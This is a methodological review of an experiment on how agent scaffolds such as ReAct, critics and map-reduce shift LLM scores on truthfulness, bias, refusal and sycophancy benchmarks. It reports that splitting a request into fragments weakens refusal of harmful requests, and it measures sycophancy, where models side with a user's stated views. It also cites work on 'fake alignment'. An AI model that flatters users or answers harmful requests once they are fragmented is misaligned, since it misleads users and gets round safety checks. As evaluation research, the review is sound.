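Gringras expected safety to fall steadily as scaffolds became more complex, and ranked the configurations in advance: direct call, ReAct, critic, map-reduce. The registered trend test gave a very strong result ($z = -14.88$), which seems to confirm the prediction.

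But a test like this can give a strong result even if only the last step matters. The safe rates, in order, are 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The first two steps lower the rate by less than 1 percentage point in total, and the third lowers it by more than 6. Gringras then fitted an isotonic regression, which allows drops of any size at any point instead of assuming a straight line, and found a threshold at map-reduce. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* lists the smooth decline among the predictions that failed.

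"Complexity" may also be the wrong name for what Gringras ranked. Map-reduce makes more calls than the critic scaffold, but it is also the only one of the four configurations in which the model has to answer some calls without the full question. The sudden drop is more consistent with missing information than with the number of steps. Because map-reduce differs in both ways, its result alone can't show which one caused the drop, and Gringras ran separate experiments to find the cause.

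### How far the results reach

The design is strong within its limits because the same model answered the same items with and without each scaffold, so we can reasonably attribute the difference to the scaffold. This applies only to Gringras's code and prompts, and another developer's map-reduce could behave quite differently. In a small side test with DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 pp, while a version built in the LangChain framework, whose workers also saw the original question, lost 4 pp. Fifty questions are too few for precise figures, but the gap is large.

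Peer-reviewed work also shows that the choice of design can matter a great deal. In *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025), a search for safer multi-agent designs raised safety scores substantially. A single implementation therefore cannot represent every scaffold that shares its name.

Map-reduce provides a clear counterexample, which is enough to show that a direct-call score may not hold inside a scaffold. But showing that ReAct or critic scaffolds are generally safe would require testing many versions of them, including versions with live web search, memory and tools that can change things. Gringras tested one mild version of each, so the finding of equivalence should not reassure anyone who is about to connect an agent to a company's email.

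Gringras also left out severe harms, partly because testing them could reveal new methods of attack. We can't infer from the results on bias and truthfulness how map-reduce would handle a request for dangerous instructions. Workers that receive only harmless-looking fragments might refuse less often, or the splitter might refuse before sending any out.

The results also depend on which models were tested. The experiment included no small models and no specialised reasoning models, and all six models date from February 2026 or earlier. Newer models may be better at splitting questions or at ignoring a worker's bad note. They could also be worse, since among these six the effect of map-reduce ranged from a slight gain to a loss of more than 15 pp.

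### The model that helped build its own test

Gringras built the testing pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models in the experiment. This work involves many small decisions, such as how to word a prompt, when to retry a failed call and which forms of answer to accept. A model that helps with these decisions may bias them towards its own habits without anyone noticing.

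Gringras disclosed the problem and repeated the analysis without Opus, which left 49,670 responses. The loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 pp but remained highly significant, with an NNH of about 18. The small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer significant. So the main finding does not depend on Opus, although it accounts for almost a quarter of the original 7.3 pp loss.

Dropping Opus's answers doesn't remove its influence on the pipeline, however, because Opus helped write the prompts given to the other five models and build the parser that processed their answers. If those prompts suited Opus but confused the other models, the analysis without Opus would still reflect the full effect of that confusion.

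Gringras also argues that if the pipeline favoured Opus, Opus should have done well in every configuration, but it had the largest map-reduce loss of the six models, at 15.5 pp. This counts against a general bias. It doesn't exclude a narrower one, because a pipeline that happened to suit Opus's direct answers would raise its starting score and make any later fall look bigger.

The comparison between configurations is less exposed to this problem than the ranking of models. A bias that raises a model's score equally with and without a scaffold cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. It can still affect the ranking, where Opus had the highest direct-call score of the five models that Gringras tested on all four benchmarks. Gringras considers the risk from these small design decisions moderate and says the best check would be a replication with a pipeline built on a different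 model.

### Replication and outside evidence

The code is public, and Gringras has invited others to test specific claims. The first is that map-reduce lowers measured safety on multiple-choice benchmarks by about 7 percentage points, and that others can reproduce this with the published prompts and "any frontier model". Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of the experiment, and there is no sign that the paper has passed peer review.

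That wording is too strong for Gringras's own data. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by only 1.6 pp and Llama 4's by 1.0 pp. A replication that used either model alone would probably seem to refute the claim, even if the average over all six models was right. A fair test would need several models, and preferably the same items.

The closest independent comparison is in *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents that work in realistic project folders. *SABER* ran the same 100 tasks, with the same workspaces and judging, in three harnesses: its own ReAct loop, LangGraph and Pi. On average, agents finished safely or refused for good reason in 26.2%, 25.5% and 26.0% of runs, respectively. Model rankings on this measure were also very similar across harnesses, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97.

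The configurations differed most in how often the agents failed because they were not capable of the task. The rate was 11.3% of runs with the ReAct loop, 22.1% with LangGraph and 20.9% with Pi. An evaluator who counted only harmful outcomes might therefore have credited LangGraph and Pi with better safety, even though part of the difference came from these more frequent failures.

*SABER* tested agents that take real actions in a workspace and reports similar safe rates across harnesses, which fits Gringras's finding that some scaffold changes make little difference on average. With only 100 tasks, though, the comparison could easily miss an effect of 1 or 2 percentage points. It also doesn't include direct calls, so the evidence for the map-reduce loss still comes from a single pipeline.

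## Differences between models and between safety properties

ReAct and the critic scaffold each lowered the average safe rate by 0.8 pp, well inside the 2 pp margin that Gringras set for equivalence. But these averages combine four benchmarks and six models, and some of the individual effects are more than ten times as large and go in opposite directions.

### Results on each benchmark

The table gives each scaffold's change from direct calls in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

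| Benchmark | Direct safe rate | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3), equivalent | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Refusal | 74.5% | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3), equivalent | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7), equivalent | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |

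On average, ReAct and critics preserve safety, but ReAct does not do so on refusal, and the critic does not on BBQ. Eight results miss the margin, though not all of them show harm. Four are clear losses, three are clear gains, and the other, map-reduce on sycophancy, misses by less than a tenth of a point.

Nearly all of ReAct's average loss comes from the refusal set. On the other three benchmarks combined, ReAct raised the safe rate by about 0.2 pp, calculated from the table. Comparing each model's overall and multiple-choice results implies that DeepSeek's refusal score fell by about 11 pp and Mistral's by about 9 pp, while Llama 4's hardly changed. A lower refusal score can mean more needless refusals or more harmful replies, so we can't tell from this result whether pressure to finish a task weakened refusal.

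Map-reduce had the opposite effect on this benchmark. Gringras reports a gain of 6.7 pp on items with a usable response in both configurations and 8.4 pp across all records. GPT-5.2 improved, needlessly refusing 37.1% of harmless requests under map-reduce, compared with 57.1% when called directly. But Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because most of the requests are harmless, the score can rise even as a model answers more of the harmful ones.

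Gringras used TruthfulQA as a control, predicting that no scaffold would affect it, but map-reduce caused its largest loss there, with a number needed to harm (NNH) of 5. DeepSeek's safe rate on TruthfulQA fell by 37.8 pp under map-reduce and rose by 9.7 pp under the critic scaffold, a gap of 47.5 pp.

The critic's gain on TruthfulQA is this experiment's best evidence that scaffolds catch errors. If they do, the gains should be largest where models do worst alone. But on the sycophancy set, where two-thirds of the direct answers were sycophantic, the critic's gain was only 2.1 pp, probably because it missed most of the errors.

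### Lost accuracy and added bias

The critic's 7.6 pp loss on BBQ came entirely from the half of the benchmark where the passage contains the answer, in which accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% in the other half, where "unknown" is correct, so the overall loss is not clear evidence of a rise in prejudice. Among the models for which Gringras gives a figure, GPT-5.2 lost the most, at 11.9 pp across both halves, and DeepSeek lost 9.6 pp.

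Researchers who use BBQ often report a bias score next to accuracy. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of the test for Pakistan, gives this formula for items whose passage contains the answer:

$$s_{\text{DIS}} = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}\right) - 1$$

The score is 0 if the model's answers favour neither the stereotype nor its opposite, and it excludes all "unknown" answers. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version, explains that picking "unknown" when the passage gives the answer is a failure of question answering, not bias.

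Suppose a model faces 100 such items, and the right answer fits the stereotype in half of them. It names the right person 90 times, 45 times in each half, and answers "unknown" 10 times. Its accuracy is 90% and its bias score is 2(45/90) − 1 = 0. After a critic objects, the model changes 22 of its correct answers to "unknown", 11 in each half. Accuracy drops to 68%, but the bias score is 2(34/68) − 1, which is still 0. If the critic objected mainly to answers that fit a stereotype, the score would turn negative, meaning that the model now leaned against stereotypes.

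The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean more bias. A separate experiment with review instructions also produced more "cannot be determined" answers on items of this kind. The lower accuracy is still a problem for users who ask about a document and are wrongly told that it doesn't contain the answer.

DeepSeek under map-reduce is a much worse case. On items where the passage does not support any accusation, the share of answers that Gringras counts as biased rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. Excess caution can't explain this, because the cautious answer was the correct one. Map-reduce and the critic have nearly the same average loss on BBQ (8.3 and 7.6 pp), so someone who saw only the averages would have no reason to treat the two configurations differently.

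Losing the passage may not be enough to cause such a rise. The original *BBQ* paper (2021) tested an older model, UnifiedQA, with only the question and the three options. The model scored about the same on accuracy and bias as it did with passages that leave the answer open. In map-reduce, the workers usually lose the options as well.

### Results for each model

| Model | Direct safe rate | ReAct (pp) | Critic (pp) | Map-reduce (pp) |
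|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's direct rate is not comparable with the others, because it leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores.

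Opus and DeepSeek have almost the same map-reduce loss, but their results on individual benchmarks differ. DeepSeek lost 37.8 pp on TruthfulQA and gained about 19 on refusal. Opus lost 24.7 pp on TruthfulQA, 16.8 on sycophancy and about 19 on refusal. Its refusal loss is a large exception to the general finding that map-reduce improves refusal scores, which rose by about 15 pp for Mistral and about 9 for Llama 4. (The refusal figures are again calculated from each model's overall and multiple-choice results.)

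Map-reduce had large effects on Llama 4 that a developer could miss by looking only at the overall change of +0.9 pp. The model gained 18.8 pp on sycophancy and about 9 pp on refusal, so it must have lost about 7 pp on BBQ and TruthfulQA combined. Gringras also measured the gap between each model's best and worst configurations on each benchmark. These gaps averaged 13.6 pp for Llama 4, 27.7 pp for DeepSeek and 6.1 pp for Gemini.

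Some of these results are partly due to answers that the program could not parse. Under map-reduce, the share of Opus's multiple-choice answers with this problem rose from 0.3% to 5.7%. Excluding them reduces its multiple-choice loss from 14.7 to 10.7 pp. Excluding unparseable answers also turns Gemini's 1.6 pp loss under ReAct into a 0.6 pp gain, but it slightly increases DeepSeek's loss, from 23.1 to 25.0 pp.

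The figures for individual models are also less settled than the average. In the February brief, Gringras reported map-reduce losses of 3.3 pp for Llama 4, 3.2 pp for Mistral and 11.2 pp for Opus. The October figures are a gain of 0.9 pp for Llama 4 and losses of 6.1 pp for Mistral and 15.5 pp for Opus. The average loss is 7.3 pp in both months.

A model's direct score is a poor guide to how it will react to map-reduce. Across the 23 combinations of model and benchmark, higher direct scores went with larger map-reduce losses, but the correlation was modest (−0.41, $p = 0.0495$). Some of it may be an artefact, because the loss is calculated from the direct score, so a model that scored well by chance when called directly will seem to lose more. A model that starts at 11% also has little room to fall.

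### The sycophancy reversal

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a percentage point, but two of the five models moved by more than 15 points, in opposite directions. The table gives the share of answers that did not side with the user. Its last three columns concern persona details, facts about the user's politics, values or stated opinions that the splitter copied into the sub-questions.

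| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (pp) | Items with copied details | Map-reduce, no details copied | Map-reduce, details copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 50.4% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 58.0% | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 29.8% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 26.9% | 47.0% | 42.3% |
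| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 25.8% | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 | 38.3% | 39.7% | 25.4% |

With direct calls, Opus was the least sycophantic of the five models. Under map-reduce it came third, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral. Llama 4 was last in both configurations, but the gap between first and last shrank from 38 percentage points to 16.

Copied persona details might explain why the models diverged. In a hypothetical item, a committed libertarian asks whether a new tax is a good idea. One splitter might write, "What are the arguments for and against the tax?", while another might write, "How would a libertarian view the tax?" The second wording prompts the worker to give the user's own opinion, which the reducer then receives as if it were a finding.

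The data fit this explanation. Models sided with the user on 74.6% of items where the splitter had copied at least one persona detail and on 60.3% of the rest. Siding with the user was most strongly associated with mentions of political leaning. It had almost no association with mentions of the user's job, location or age, which suggests that longer or more detailed sub-questions do not fully explain the effect. Models that copied persona details more often also tended to become more sycophantic under map-reduce (rank correlation 0.9), but this result is based on only five models.

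Gringras also compared each answer with the same model's direct answer to the same item. Without copied details, 241 answers changed from sycophantic to independent and 176 changed the other way. With copied details, 95 changed from sycophantic to independent and 154 changed the other way. The average barely changed because the net shift of 65 answers toward independence in the first group nearly cancelled the net shift of 59 toward sycophancy in the second.

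This doesn't prove that the copied details caused the sycophancy. Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results and sorted the items by what the splitter had written, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, splitters probably mention politics most often on political questions, and a scaffold could make models more agreeable on those questions whatever the workers receive. The reducer also receives the user's full description every time, so keeping it from the workers doesn't remove the pressure to agree. The program found details by searching for set word patterns, so it couldn't distinguish mentions that supported the user's view from those that argued against it. A proper test would give the same workers and reducer two sets of sub-questions for the same items, one with the persona details and one without.

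### How the weights change the answer

A composite score is a weighted average, so its change under a scaffold depends on the weight $w_b$ of each benchmark:

$$RD = \sum_b w_b \, RD_b, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

Equal weights shrink the map-reduce loss and raise the NNH from Gringras's 14 (this is arithmetic from the published figures, before rounding):

$$RD = \frac{-19.35 - 8.31 + 6.68 + 0.24}{4} \approx -5.2 \text{ pp}, \qquad NNH = \frac{1}{0.052} \approx 19$$

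Map-reduce comes out as an improvement if refusal counts for more than about 58% of the score and the other three benchmarks share the rest equally. Someone who runs a helpline that too often turns away harmless questions might choose such weights.

A test's effect on a ranking by average score depends on how widely the models' scores vary, as well as on its share of the items. BBQ, the bias test, supplies almost a third of the items, more than the sycophancy set, but the models' direct scores on it lie within 6.6 pp of each other. Their direct scores on the sycophancy set span 38.0 pp, so sycophancy affects the ranking much more than bias does.

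### Why scaffold type explains so little variance

Gringras calculated how much of the variation in verdicts each factor accounts for, using eta-squared, which divides the variation associated with a factor by the total variation. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%, about 33 times less. The small figure for scaffolds does not by itself show that they hardly matter.

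The share is small mostly because the verdicts are yes-or-no. The safe rates of the four configurations average about 73.7%, and their average squared distance from that mean is 0.00086. A yes-or-no verdict that is "safe" 73.7% of the time has a variance of 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. The ratio of the two is 0.0044, or roughly the half a percent that Gringras reports. An effect that adds one unsafe response in every 14 queries accounts for so little of the variance because individual verdicts vary so much for other reasons.

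The blog post *r squared of 1* (2012) gives a medical example of the same arithmetic. A treatment that raises survival from 50% to 60% explains only 1% of the variance in who lives, though it saves ten more people in every hundred. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, similarly found that differences in baseball players' skill explain far less of the variance in a single at-bat than people expect. A scaffold's effect recurs with every query, like a batter's small advantage at each at-bat.

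Variance shares also depend on what the experimenter chose to compare. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* gives the example of reading ability, where age explains a lot of the variance if the children are 5, 10 and 15, and very little if they are 10, 10.2 and 10.4. Gringras's experiment has three configurations with nearly equal averages and one that differs, which keeps the scaffold share low. The benchmark share is high largely because one benchmark, the sycophancy set, is much harder than the rest. In the direct calls alone, benchmark accounts for about 21% of the variance, but only about 3% if the sycophancy set is left out (again calculated from the published rates).

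Opposite effects on different benchmarks also cancel out in the share of variance attributed to scaffold alone. Map-reduce lowers TruthfulQA scores and raises refusal scores, and that difference is counted in the interaction between scaffold and benchmark. The interaction accounts for 1.5% of the variance, about three times as much as scaffold alone. The variance figures are a reason not to rely on a scaffold's average effect, but operators can't use them to estimate how much harm a particular configuration will do.

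### Whether one score can rank the models

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, can help decide whether a composite score is reliable enough to use. It separates the sources of error in a score, such as the choice of questions or of markers. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, applied it to human and machine marking of a Chinese language exam. In Gringras's version, models take the place of students, and the question is whether they would keep their relative positions on other benchmarks and in other scaffolds. The standard coefficient is

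$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the models' lasting differences and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. A value of 1 means the composite would rank models the same way whatever the tester had picked, and 0 means the ranking reflects nothing lasting.

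Gringras found $G = 0.251$. The estimated model variance is about 0.00069, so the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 pp, compared with about 4.5 pp for the error. Most of the error arises because different models do well on different benchmarks. Adding benchmarks would therefore raise $G$, and Gringras projects that it would reach 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

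The 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be anywhere from useless to very good. The analysis leaves out Gemini, and the remaining five models are too few to estimate reliably how much models differ in general. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use model judges. Extra items and judgments make the error easier to estimate, but only extra systems add evidence on how systems differ. Gringras's estimate also changes a lot with the choice of data. Dropping sycophancy raises it to 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37, both with intervals that still start at zero.

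In February, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reported $G$ as 0.000, with an interval up to 0.752, and concluded that no composite of these benchmarks had any reliability. That conclusion was too strong even then, because the interval allowed for fairly good reliability. The October result doesn't support using a composite to decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't prove that a composite is worthless.

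The better argument against a single score is that it combines different properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that at least three separate factors were needed to describe how models differ on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Scores on the copyright items, for instance, depend partly on whether a model has memorised the text, while scores on the other items depend more on how willing it is to refuse. Two models can therefore have the same total score but quite different weaknesses.

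Models that do well on one safety benchmark can tend to do badly on another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), models' estimated abilities on TruthfulQA and AHB, another safety benchmark, had a correlation of −0.56. Averaging such scores cancels part of the information in each. This is a particular risk with refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on harmful requests and none on harmless ones. Reversing the direction of one refusal score made a composite more coherent without changing any of its benchmarks.

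Tests of agents raise the same difficulty. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines whether a model's score on one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for its score on another. After adjusting for general knowledge, it found the strongest association with an outside measure between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so even this correlation gives little support for a general safety score.

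## Experiments on why map-reduce lowers the score

Map-reduce lowered the average safe rate by 7.3 pp in the main experiment, but a map-reduce run differs from a direct call in several ways. It makes about five calls instead of one, produces more text before the answer, adds instructions, and has workers answer without seeing the whole question. Gringras ran follow-up experiments to test some of these differences separately.

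Gringras at first favoured the explanation that map-reduce in effect turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which models answer differently. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the workers don't see the options. The study's companion web page describes the losses as "largely explained by format conversion", but the October version of the paper no longer makes this claim. The experiments support the idea that workers do worse without the options, but contradict the rest of the explanation.

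### What reached the workers

Gringras logged the text of each call in 150 map-reduce runs and searched it for option markers such as "(A)". The markers appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitter. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third.

The splitter receives the whole item, so the other 75 runs probably used questions without lettered options, such as the refusal requests. If so, only half of the runs had options to lose, and the workers' rates should be roughly doubled. Even then, fewer than one worker in ten would have had the options.

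The options therefore disappear when the splitter writes the sub-questions, though the reducer still has them. A search for labels would miss an option that the splitter had paraphrased, and it can't show whether the missing options affected the answer.

Workers may also fail to recognise a doubtful request when they see only part of it. In an exploratory analysis of three models, Gringras divided the refusal rate of the intermediate calls by that of the final answers. On clear-cut questions the ratio was 0.66 for DeepSeek, 0.78 for Opus and 1.29 for GPT-5.2. On borderline questions it was only 0.06 to 0.10, as we would expect if a fragment of a borderline request usually looks harmless.

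A pilot on TruthfulQA first raised the suspicion that map-reduce lowers the score because answer options go missing. DeepSeek answered only 33.3% of 57 questions correctly under map-reduce, whose workers never received the options. Gringras compared this with a Recursive Language Model, a scaffold that passes most of the material on to its sub-calls. With that scaffold, 87.9% of DeepSeek's sub-calls included the options, and its accuracy was 80.0%.

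But the second figure comes from five questions, all with a longer context. Map-reduce itself reached 69.7% on 66 questions with a longer context, although its workers still lacked the options. The pilot was a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, but it also suggested that something besides the options affected the score.

### Giving the options back

To test the hypothesis, Gringras added the answer options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The test used 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Each item already had a direct answer and an ordinary map-reduce answer from the main experiment, so the result can be expressed as the share of the loss that the change made good:

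$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{options}} - s_{\text{map-reduce}}}{s_{\text{direct}} - s_{\text{map-reduce}}}$$

Here $s$ is the number of safe answers. Opus gave 189 safe answers when called directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 when the workers had the options:

$$\frac{186 - 157}{189 - 157} = \frac{29}{32} \approx 91\%$$

Three other models recovered 66%, 63% and 40% of their losses. Llama 4 recovered none.

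This is stronger evidence than the logs because Gringras changed what the workers received and then measured the result.

The recovery percentages are not very precise. Opus lost only 32 items under map-reduce, so each item changes its recovery by about 3 percentage points. If Opus had given five fewer safe answers with the options restored, its safe rate would have been only 2.5 pp lower, but its recovery would have been 75% instead of 91%. Recovery is even less stable for models that lost fewer items.

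The experiment also compared new responses with stored ones, so any other difference between the two runs would be counted as an effect of the options. Gringras advises designers who want to keep the options in their own scaffolds to check the benefit with matched items, runs and scoring.

Unreadable answers could also matter, since they accounted for over a quarter of Opus's multiple-choice loss under map-reduce in the main experiment. If the new prompts led to clearer final answers, the improvement would appear as recovered safety even if the model's judgement had not changed.

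The largest difficulty is that a list of options contains information about the question. In the example of the deleted files, one worker was asked whether a 71-year-old or a 24-year-old is more likely to delete files by mistake. If that worker also received the options "Walter", "Dev" and "Cannot be determined", the options would show that the original question is about two particular people and that the answer may be unknown. Adding the options therefore restores some of the context along with the format, and it adds an instruction that ordinary workers never had.

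In March, Gringras attributed the recovered share of the loss to format and the rest, 11% to 60% depending on the model, to a genuine alignment effect. The October version drops this split because the 200 items cover only two of the four benchmarks. The split would be doubtful even for those two, because the loss not recovered by the options could come from a missing passage, a badly worded sub-question or chance.

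### The same questions without options

Researchers already knew that safety scores depend on the format of the question. *Fake Alignment* (2023) tested models on open-ended safety questions and multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All of them did almost perfectly on the open-ended questions, but some did badly at picking the safe option, even though they had done well on multiple-choice tests of ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo did well in both formats, scoring 96% on the multiple-choice safety questions.

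The paper calls this "fake alignment" because, in its view, a model can memorise safe answers without learning to recognise them. An experiment gives that view some support. After further training on the questions and their correct answers, models could reproduce the open-ended answers perfectly, but their multiple-choice results changed by only +12% and −4%.

Answer format can also change which model appears most biased. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models on modified BBQ questions about gender identity, using fixed options, a rating scale and open-ended answers. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three with fixed options and the least biased with open-ended answers.

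Part of the reason may be that a list of options lets a model answer by comparison. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes choose the least wrong option without identifying the right answer. Being able to compare options usually raises scores on tests of ability. Gringras cites work by Myrzakhan and colleagues in which removing the options lowered accuracy by about 25 points on average.

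Gringras measured the gap by giving five models 220 items in both formats. Each model answered every item in two setups per format, for a total of 4,400 responses. The items include 10 from the control test of facts about AI and 50 from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the effect of map-reduce in the main experiment.

| Test | Items | With options | Without options | Gap (pp) | Map-reduce in the main experiment (pp) |
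|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | +0.2 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 | No significant loss |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | Not tested |

Removing the options raised scores on all three safety tests and lowered them on MMLU. Some of the gaps come from a small number of responses. The 5.7 pp gap on TruthfulQA is a difference of 17 responses, with 300 in each format, and the gap on facts about AI is one response out of 100. The BBQ gap was 16.2 pp in the March version and has since shrunk. The open-ended rate was 99.2% in both versions, so only the multiple-choice rate changed.

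The sycophancy gap ranged from 2.9 pp for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 pp for Opus. As a result, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model when given options, and Opus was the least sycophantic without them.

These gaps may partly reflect grading as well as changes in behaviour, because a model judge graded the open-ended replies, with separate criteria for each benchmark. A judge that scored the safety questions slightly too leniently would produce a gap in the same direction.

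The results are strong evidence against the idea that map-reduce lowers scores by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. If that were its only effect, scores should have risen by about 5 percentage points on BBQ, 6 on TruthfulQA and 20 on sycophancy. Instead, they fell on BBQ and TruthfulQA and barely changed on sycophancy. Some other effect must have offset the expected gain on sycophancy and outweighed it on the other two.

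The results likely differ because the map-reduce workers haven't read the passage, so they never conclude that it leaves the answer uncertain. In the format experiment, every call received the full question. The March version suggested instead that workers reach a suitably uncertain answer in open-ended form, and the benchmark then forces the scaffold to choose a letter. That is less likely because the reducer has the options, and a worker's note that "the passage doesn't say who did it" points directly to "Cannot be determined".

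This also changes how we should read the second setup in that experiment, which sent the full question to several calls and combined their answers. In March, Gringras called this setup map-reduce, reported that it made almost no difference within either format, typically less than 2 percentage points, and concluded that the scaffold does no harm once the format is held constant.

No call in this setup had to work from a fragment, and the October version states that the experiment doesn't capture what happens when a scaffold removes options while splitting a task. The small differences still suggest that using several calls and combining their answers does little damage by itself when each call can see everything.

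### Longer reasoning in one call

A map-reduce run also produces much more text before the final answer, which could cause errors even if no information is lost. Gringras tested this with a prompt that asked the model to reason at length but kept the question whole. The instructions, options and answer format matched those of a direct call. Five models answered 200 items: 100 from TruthfulQA, 50 from BBQ and 50 from the test of facts about AI.

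| Model | Longer reasoning (pp) | Map-reduce (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 | −10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.2 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 | −30.0 |

Longer reasoning had little effect on most models and helped Gemini, while map-reduce lowered every model's score on the same items. The two columns are not perfectly comparable because the reasoning figures leave out unreadable answers, while the map-reduce figures include all 200 items and come from a separate run with its own direct baseline. At most 8 of the 200 answers were unreadable in any condition, so leaving them out could shift a reasoning figure by about 4 percentage points, which isn't enough to close the gap for any of the five models.

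A quarter of the items test factual recall, so the figures measure accuracy more than safety. They are still good evidence that the length of the reasoning doesn't cause the drop in score. But they are not evidence about the effect of the number of calls, because all the reasoning took place in a single call.

### Stricter instructions with the same number of calls

To separate the effect of a chain of calls from the effect of its instructions, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied the strength of the review instructions to look for a fault. The fault was bias on BBQ and a common misconception on TruthfulQA. Six models answered 300 items from each benchmark at four levels of strictness, from a baseline called "passthrough" up to "aggressive", which produced 14,400 records. The table gives accuracy on BBQ.

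| Model | Passthrough | Minimal | Moderate | Aggressive | Change from passthrough to aggressive (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 89.7% | −4.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 87.7% | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 91.0% | 83.3% | 79.0% | −12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 79.7% | −13.0 |
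| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 66.7% | −22.0 |

With minimal instructions, no model's score moved more than 4 pp from its baseline. The strictest instructions lowered every model's score, though not always in even steps. On TruthfulQA, however, they raised scores by 0.4 to 18.7 pp. The number of calls was the same throughout, so the wording of the instructions must account for most of the difference.

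This convincingly explains why the critic scaffold lowered scores on BBQ and raised them on TruthfulQA in the main experiment. An instruction to look for bias can make a model doubt even correct answers that blame somebody. In the March analysis, the losses occurred only on BBQ items whose passage contains the answer, where Mistral's accuracy fell by 44 percentage points. Looking for misconceptions is more useful on TruthfulQA because its questions are designed to elicit them.

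The instructions explain much less of the drop under map-reduce. Its prompts don't ask for a strict review, and its largest loss was on TruthfulQA, where such reviews help. The step that splits the question may sometimes add a sub-question about bias unprompted, which could make the final answer overcautious. But overcaution would not explain why DeepSeek gave far more biased answers under map-reduce on BBQ items where caution was correct.

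A model's sensitivity to instructions also doesn't predict its sensitivity to format. GPT-5.2 had the smallest format gap on sycophancy but the second-largest loss in this experiment, while Opus had the largest format gap and the smallest loss.

Gringras presents this experiment as descriptive. The registered plan was to use new items, run statistical tests, and leave out unreadable answers and technical errors. However, all 600 items also appear in the main experiment, and the reported results include no statistical tests and do not leave out the unreadable answers or errors. The effect on BBQ went in the same direction in all six models, so it is probably real, but the exact sizes are less certain.

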